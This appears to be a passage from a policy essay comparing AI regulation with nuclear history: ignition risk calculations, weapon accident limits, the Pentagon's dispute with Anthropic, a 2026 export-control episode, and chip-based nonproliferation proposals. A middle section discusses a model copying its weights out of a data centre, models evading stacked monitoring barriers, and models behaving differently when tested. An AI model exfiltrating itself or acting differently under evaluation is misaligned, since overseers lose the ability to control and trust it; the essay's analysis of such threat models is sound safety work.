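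P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and two colleagues developed this point in a 2010 paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the calculation had a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and that such an error would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition. The overall chance of ignition would then be 1 in 100,000, over three times the limit Buck reported. To get below that limit, the project would have needed more confidence in its reasoning. A larger safety factor would have helped only if it made a serious error less likely.

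Three in a million is also less cautious than it sounds, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and a risk of that size amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, with input from experts who have no stake in it. A dispute over a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows why. In 1999 physicists reviewing its safety claimed a "comfortable margin of error" for a bound that still allowed roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They thought on theoretical grounds that the true risk was far lower, and dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

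In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark argued that companies building superintelligence should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of it, as PC Gamer reported in *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Publishing the figure would let outsiders challenge the assumptions behind it. But a company without a theory of how control fails would be guessing, as Bethe thought Compton had, and a precise percentage could hide the fact that it was a guess.

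### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Ord puts the predicted yield at 5 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* at 5 to 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* at 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had assumed that one component of the fuel would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the component they were counting on. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

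Ord takes the Castle Bravo error as a reason to doubt the ignition calculation too. By 1954 weapons scientists knew more about fusion than the Berkeley group had, and had spent longer on the problem, yet they still made a major error. Ord thinks the chance of such an error should be below 1% when the world is at stake, and Castle Bravo makes it hard to claim that the ignition calculation met that standard. Wartime secrecy had also ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which could have biased their checking. Ord suggests that the project could have assigned one team to argue against going ahead and another to work through the physics independently.

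The two calculations had different aims, however. The Bravo designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, so they entered zero for a reaction they thought unimportant. LA-602 calculated an upper limit, using the highest rate that could be justified for a reaction nobody had measured. Neglecting a reaction distorts a best estimate much more than an upper limit, but an upper limit can still be wrong if a reaction is never considered. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 did not consider how neutrons from a bomb would turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere.

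The outcry over Castle Bravo contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American tests in the atmosphere. The islanders downwind had no say in whether the test went ahead. Americans gained a limited say in such decisions in 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act began requiring federal agencies to publish the expected environmental effects of major projects.

The following year, opponents used the act to challenge Cannikin, an underground test of about five megatons on Amchitka Island in Alaska. They feared the test would cause earthquakes, a tsunami or a radioactive leak, and argued in court that the Atomic Energy Commission's environmental statement was inadequate. The Supreme Court voted four to three not to stop the test, and the commission detonated the device the same day. Even a win would only have obliged the commission to disclose more about the dangers,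 because the act does not require an agency to prove that a project is safe.

### Limits on accidents

Weapons also have to be stored, and moved by road and air, and the government did adopt numerical safety standards for these activities. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* gives two limits for a weapon that has not received a signal to arm. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident.

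The limits were set in 1968, after a series of accidents. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons-safety engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. The review became public in 2013.

These standards had to be far stricter than the goals for reactors because there were so many weapons. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s. If each had a 1 in a billion chance of detonating by accident in normal conditions, the chance that at least one would was about 3 in 100,000.

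Engineers cannot confirm a figure like one in a billion by testing complete weapons, so they rely on several separate barriers, test each one, and combine the results. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand accidents and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same accident once in a million. If the same fire can disable both, the true figure may be nearer to one in a thousand. Most of the argument for safety therefore depends on showing that the barriers fail independently.

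The limits cover only accidents. The military expects a weapon never to detonate without a valid order and always to detonate with one, but no safety standard covers whether the order would be wise. The weapons laboratories review one another's work, which helps catch mistakes, but they all work for the government that owns the weapons.

### What an AI developer could copy

For some narrow dangers, an AI developer could make an argument very like the one in LA-602. One such danger is that a model copies itself out of the company's data centre. If its parameters occupy 2,000 gigabytes and the hardware lets no more than 5 gigabytes a day leave the building, a full copy would take at least 400 days, or 40 if the model compressed itself tenfold. An outside engineer could check both the size of the model and the limit on data leaving the building. The developer doesn't have to know the model's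 goals, because the calculation assumes that it sends out as much data as the hardware allows.

This covers one route to one kind of harm. A thief could carry out a disk, or the company could raise the limit because it slowed customers down. An AI agent could also do great damage while running on the company's own machines. LA-602 could rule out so much because any fire that spreads through the air, whatever starts it, must produce energy faster than it loses energy. Nobody has found a comparable condition that every loss of control must satisfy.

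Pessimistic assumptions also become less useful as models improve. If a model can't plan an attack even when testers do everything they can to help it, the developer can assume the worst about its intentions and still conclude that this danger is small. If the model could carry out the attack, the same assumption implies that it is dangerous. The developer then has to argue that the model won't attack, which requires evidence about its motives. That evidence is much harder to get, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas nitrogen reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

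The accident limits apply only partly to AI. A developer can surround a model with monitoring, access controls and human approval, and measure how often each one fails. Multiplying those failure rates could understate the overall risk, because a model able to get past one barrier may be more likely to get past the next, and a person trying to misuse it will look for a method that defeats them all. As with bombs, the resulting figure would not cover harm from people the company has authorised to use the system.

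AI developers could check their work better than the wartime project did. Before training, they can write down which results would make them stop, much as Compton and Oppenheimer stated a condition for stopping, and let somebody outside the company decide whether those results have appeared. They can pay a separate team to look for flaws in the safety argument. Outside testers can also know what danger they are measuring, unlike the experimenters at Oak Ridge. Commercial secrecy gets in the way of some of these checks, but it is harder to justify than wartime secrecy.

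Even a perfect check by one developer protects people only from that developer's system. Ord recounts that Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction, and got no final answer. If Teller's fear had been correct, a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere regardless of what Compton had decided in Michigan.

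## The case that nuclear-scale stakes call for state control

Some writers take the comparison with nuclear weapons more literally than supporters of licensing do. The United States never let companies own nuclear warheads, so it never asked them to prove that warheads were safe. These writers argue that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, the government will control who builds the most capable models and what anyone may do with them. The argument reached a wide audience in early 2026, when the American military had a dispute with one of its AI suppliers.

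### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied AI models to the Pentagon, including for classified work, on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier's products out of military work. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work the same day.

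The courts have since split over the designation, which Hegseth had based on two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking military operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely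 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Weapons engineers would recognise the majority's concern, because a bomb has to work whenever the military gives a valid order, and nobody can promise that if the supplier may refuse. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's safety restrictions themselves as the hazard.

### Thompson, Smith and Aschenbrenner

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, used the quarrel to make the best-known argument for state control, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. In January, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had attacked the American decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China as "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson began by asking what would follow if that were literally true.

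He argues that international law binds a country only as far as somebody can enforce it, so what a state is free to do depends on what others can do to it. The United States could bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but it cannot treat North Korea, which has them, the same way. Such a capability therefore limits what the United States can do when somebody else holds it. If AI becomes a capability of this kind, a company that builds it and insists on deciding how the military may use it is building a power base that could rival the military, and no government would tolerate that. He concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves those decisions to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

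Thompson presents this as a prediction about how states behave, so a person could accept it and still dread the result. He grants that current models come nowhere near rivalling the US military and says he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He also separates his argument from one by Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who holds that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control a democracy's armed forces. Thompson agrees with Luckey, but his own argument would apply just as well to a dictatorship.

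The North Korean example supports the forecast less well than it appears to. North Korea limits America's options because it could retaliate with its weapons. Anthropic had threatened nobody. It had declined to sell something, which constrains a government only if the government cannot buy the same thing elsewhere, and here the government did so within hours. Amodei's remark was also about a different policy, keeping chips away from a rival state. That is a case for nonproliferation, and a person can believe it without thinking that American firms should lose control of the chips they own.

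In the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, economist and blogger Noah Smith reached Thompson's conclusion by arguing from the state's monopoly on force. A government that a private militia can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone. That is why Americans may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb, or even a tank with a working main gun. The owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military but could destroy any city, and nobody could prevent it. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least that powerful. Smith reasons that a company demanding full control of it is in effect demanding to own nuclear weapons. He considers Amodei a friend and dislikes Hegseth's methods, but he thinks Anthropic can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

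Much of this argument depends on expectations about what AI will become. A ban on private tanks applies to tanks that exist, but with AI a government would have to act on forecasts, many of them from people with something to sell, or wait until the forecasts came true. Waiting is risky if Smith is right, because a company that already had a weapon of mass destruction might be able to resist the state. He therefore predicts that states will try to seize control once AI is likely to become such a weapon. The timing therefore depends on how well anyone can judge the danger in advance, and a safety regulator faces the same difficulty.

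Smith also fears that a customer, such as an angry teenager, could strip the safeguards from a commercial AI agent and use it to obtain a lethal virus. Taking decisions away from Anthropic's executives would not remove this danger, since a state-owned company could sell the teenager the same agent. The government would also have to restrict who could use the agent.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had similarly predicted some form of government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compared this to developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the passage and disagrees with it in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Aschenbrenner did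 not expect outright nationalisation, but thought the AI companies might end up working with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

### How the United States kept control of its bombs

The nuclear programme relied on private firms from the start. During the war, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission kept this arrangement in peacetime. The government owned the sites, the fissile material and the finished weapons, while contractors hired the staff and ran the plants. Much of that system survives. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, and a partnership that includes the University of California runs Los Alamos.

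A weapons contractor can make money, but its only customer, the government, decides what it builds. If the government dislikes the contractor, it can hire another and keep the laboratory. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed its models with private money, owned them, and sold them to the public. If the Pentagon cancelled its contract, it would lose the models.

To reproduce the nuclear arrangement, the government would have to buy the AI companies or take them. The Constitution requires it to pay compensation for property it takes, and it also needs legal authority to take it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could pass a law authorising the takeover of AI companies. But when it put the nuclear industry under state control in 1946, the government had built that industry and already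 owned it, so there were few private owners to compensate or persuade.

Government ownership of the bombs would have achieved little if anyone could publish the designs, so Congress also controlled the knowledge. The 1946 act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission had cleared for publication. Unlike ordinary government information, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule has the same default as affirmative safety, since it prohibits disclosure until the government finds it acceptable.

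The main test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government went to court, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. Warren wrote that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Advocates of requiring proof of safety before AI systems are released give a similar reason.

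The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government may treat a private person's ideas as born secret.

A similar law for AI would face harder constitutional questions. The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to stop publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. AI research consists largely of papers and computer code, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The law is less clear about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that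 training produces, which people cannot read as text. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats whether weights are speech as an open question, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and change, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026).

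Secrecy would also be hard to impose on AI in practice. In 1946 most of the important knowledge about bombs had come from a secret project whose staff were already bound to silence. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and a new secrecy law could not recall what thousands of people have read. Even for the hydrogen bomb, one determined outsider defeated the injunction against publication.

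The government could get some of the same result by contract. Companies already guard their newest training methods as trade secrets, and staff on a classified project must agree to keep its secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. These agreements would bind only people who had agreed to work for the state, far fewer than the nuclear rule covers, but that would include many of the people who know how to build the most advanced models.

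### Patel's objections

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have turned Anthropic down, because no army should depend on a supplier that may cut it off during a war. He would probably have refused the deal too. But he objects to the government's attempt to ruin the company for declining its terms, and to the broader idea that the government should take over the technology.

One of his replies is that nobody is qualified to manage the development of superintelligence, so even if private companies are a poor choice, the Pentagon or the White House would not necessarily do better. This is a good answer to anyone who recommends state control because startups are reckless, as Aschenbrenner's joke about Uber suggests. It does not answer Thompson's forecast, because governments seize things they are not qualified to run, and Thompson never claimed that this government was qualified.

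Patel also points out that Anthropic has competitors. If only one company could build nuclear weapons, he agrees, the government would not let it veto their use. But the Pentagon could sign a voluntary contract with any of half a dozen other AI firms, so he argues that it has a very weak case for overriding Anthropic's property rights. He also thinks AI is more like industrialisation than like a weapon. He concedes that if one company ever gained an insurmountable lead, and people had reason to fear that it could take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private. Patel says his real disagreement with supporters of state control is over whether this will happen, and he expects many companies to stay competitive.

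Competition among companies addresses Thompson's worry better than Smith's. Thompson worries about a supplier that dictates terms, which is hard to do when the supplier has rivals. Smith worries about private ownership of overwhelming force, and he thinks that if several companies had it, a few warlords would run the world. If five companies each owned a nuclear arsenal, having a choice of suppliers would hardly reassure a government. Smith's argument depends on whether AI really will be a weapon on that scale, which the number of competitors cannot settle.

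Patel also distrusts the government with safety regulation. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague enough for a leader to use against political opponents. A model that refused to help with mass surveillance, for example, could fail a safety review for being too autonomous. He thinks Anthropic is naive to want such a regulator, and quotes the company's view that the most advanced systems may need something closer to the regulation of nuclear energy or finance. Amodei has also likened chip sales to arming North Korea, so Anthropic's leaders have used both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy as comparisons.

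Others complained that the government had gone after only one company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, thought that private firms probably should not impose policy limits on the military. He thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and say publicly that such limits were unacceptable. The government instead turned to a power meant for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, thereby telling every American company to do business on the government's terms or lose its business. Anthropic also saw a contradiction, since officials had threatened to call it a security risk but also to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, on the ground that its models were essential.

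This is a strong complaint about how the government behaved, and it also makes the dispute a poor example of state control. A government that believed Anthropic's model was comparable to a bomb would want to own it, or at least decide who else could have it. Hegseth's order instead took the model away from the military and left it on sale to the public.

### Who decides, and whether the system is safe

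In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines that a private company built the first atomic bombs. In 1945 its head, Oppenheimer, offers President Truman two of them, fitted with a switch that disarms them over populated areas. Torenberg, who works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, thinks critics of the Pentagon have to explain why anyone else should have more say over such a weapon than the elected government. He mentions in passing that the company has written a memo on whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and has judged the risk too small to stop the project. The rest of the story is about who may drop the bomb, which would make no difference if the memo were wrong.

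State control settles who decides, but somebody still has to find out whether the system is safe, and a government can be as mistaken about that as a company. Government projects produced both the atmosphere calculation and the mistaken yield estimate for Castle Bravo. The Soviet state designed, owned and ran the Chernobyl reactor. Soviet engineers had learned by 1983 that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power, but nobody corrected the fault or properly warned the operators before the accident in 1986.

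American weapons plants also suffered from a lack of independent oversight. The Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy oversaw the safety of their own plants, which did not need the licences required for private reactors. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads, over suspected environmental crimes. The plant stopped making the parts that year and never resumed. Its contractor later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. Congress had created an independent board in 1988 to review safety at such sites, but the board can only make recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy may reject. It does not review the safety of the weapons themselves.

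Government ownership has some safety advantages. A state project would not need to release a model early to please investors, and if it replaced several competing companies, it would end the race between them. It could also guard the model's weights more closely. But the race with other countries would continue, and fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The government would also be judging its own work. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

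*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* combines state control with affirmative safety, two policies that critics of the nuclear analogy tend to present as alternatives. The state-controlled project would have to make a safety case, just as a private developer would. This combination is sensible because either owner would lose control of a system that escaped, so the reasons for wanting evidence about loss of control apply to both.

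The combination does not make the evidence easier to produce. If nobody can yet make a watertight safety case, a government project must either stop or accept weaker evidence, just as a company must. But a company that fails to persuade its regulator has to wait, while a government that runs the project, needs it for national defence and judges its own safety case can lower the standard. The requirement would be stronger if an outside judge had the legal power to halt the project, which the board for the weapons plants never had.

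State control does more about misuse, because preventing misuse is mostly a matter of deciding who may use a system. Thompson and Smith worry most about concentration of power, and state control only changes who holds that power. Patel points out that the government already has a monopoly on violence, and he fears that it would add a workforce of perfectly obedient AI soldiers, police and officials. Unlike the East German border guards in 1989, they would never refuse an order. Wasil and colleagues listed an unprecedented concentration of power among the risks that a developer should have to keep below a limit, and a government would find that limit harder to meet than most developers would.

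### The withdrawal of June 2026

While the courts considered the Pentagon's blacklisting, the administration took more direct control over AI releases. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks would determine whether the order covered it. Taking part was voluntary, and the order expressly stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence.

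Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. It sent a letter telling the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

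Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic thought that no developer could currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would in effect halt all new frontier releases.

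Anthropic was making the same complaint about a de facto moratorium, although it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear legal process. It had an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor, and the government never published its side. Officials do not seem to have insisted on perfection. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Nobody outside the talks knows how much safer the models had to become.

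The government also put pressure on other developers. While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited release of GPT-5.6. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

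Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the steps together let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, though no single step created this system. Congress has not explicitly given him that authority. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already objected in June that the executive order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

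"Licensing" is a fair description of the effect, since companies now seek the government's agreement before a major release. But a reactor company knows which rules its evidence must satisfy, and this is the difference that matters most to an AI developer trying to prove safety. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) observed in late June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a model. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported. A developer cannot build a safety case around an unwritten standard. It can only ask officials what would satisfy them, which gives the government a good deal of control over the company but provides the public with very little evidence about the model.

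Export controls were also an odd choice if the problem was a jailbreak. American customers could use the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and the order as written would not have stopped any American with an account from doing so.

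## The case for nonproliferation and control of inputs

A government does not restrict foreign AI companies by taking control of its own. Nonproliferation policy addresses that gap by limiting how many countries and groups can build a dangerous technology, whether or not they can show that it is safe.

Nuclear nonproliferation works because a bomb depends on an excludable input, meaning one that suppliers can withhold. The principles of a simple fission bomb have been public for decades, but making the fissile material takes specialised plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Several proposals for AI treat advanced chips as an excludable input too.

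### Why the Baruch Plan failed and the 1968 treaty lasted

The first American proposal went much further than today's rules. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned the world's uranium and thorium mines, overseen every nuclear plant, and licensed countries to use atomic energy peacefully (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Cheating would have been easy to recognise, because only the authority could enrich uranium and any national enrichment plant would have broken the rules, whatever its purpose.

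President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up controls afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

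Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. Better terms might not have helped. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Baruch's plan also depended on uranium being rare enough to monopolise, but by the 1950s it had turned out to be fairly common. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they let it inspect nuclear material but did not make it the owner.

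The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* was an unequal bargain. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to give them to anyone or help others make them. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, these countries kept an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and members able to share equipment and knowledge promised to do so. All members also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

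Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to stop trying to build a bomb while the United States kept its stockpile. By 1968 both countries had large arsenals, and the treaty didn't require either to give up its weapons.

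The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, compares it to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The rules became stricter after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards, and the superpowers pressed their allies to forgo nuclear weapons, offering protection to those that did. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

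Robichaud argues that most countries able to build a bomb decided it was not worth having. Controls on uranium and plutonium made a bomb slower and more expensive to acquire, while alliances made it less useful. It is hard to see what would similarly reduce a country's wish for powerful AI, so an AI regime might have to rely more on withholding the inputs.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

Safeguards are largely bookkeeping. For each accounting period, inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements and calculate:

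material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If the measurements were perfect and nobody had taken any material, the gap would be zero. To decide how large a gap matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg in uranium below that level.

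The agency also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would take to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore visit stores of plutonium metal more often than stores of fresh reactor fuel, to detect a theft before the material can be made into a weapon.

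Bookkeeping works less well at large plants. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could gradually take enough plutonium for several bombs without the loss exceeding the measurement error. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

The official quantities are partly political. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members have long underfunded it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth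 of their current values, or roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. Governments setting a limit on chips would face the same pressure to choose a number they could afford to enforce.

Safeguards inspectors do not judge whether a reactor might melt down, so a dangerous plant with perfect accounts would pass their inspection.

### Chips in place of uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for applying nonproliferation to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta. Their strategy relies on deterrence to restrain rival great powers and on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft and build in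 safeguards against customers who wanted, for example, to make a biological weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose mandatory government tests of how well AI developers' safeguards resist misuse. They do not want a licensing system or ask for airtight guarantees of safety, and the tests would require much less of a developer than proving that its system is safe.

Safety rules have a larger role in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, named the proposal after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of countries that committed to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep countries outside the group from building or acquiring high-risk systems.

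The United States and its allies could enforce nonproliferation through their hold on the chip industry. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A country that broke the rules could lose access to both the hardware and the models. Access also gives countries a reason to comply, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. However, a country given chips or model weights could keep them after breaking its promises.

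Under this plan, each government would regulate its own developers under standards the group had agreed on. Developers would test new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The agreement would cover only models with such capabilities, which developers could release only under clear rules, often with ordinary technical safeguards. A member could go further and adopt affirmative safety, but O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems.

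The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to stop the most dangerous AI development because it thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would begin with the United States and China and add other countries later. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles.

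Nobody could train a new model using more than 10^24 computing operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to report its code and data to a new international technical body and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. People could go on using existing models, but they would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

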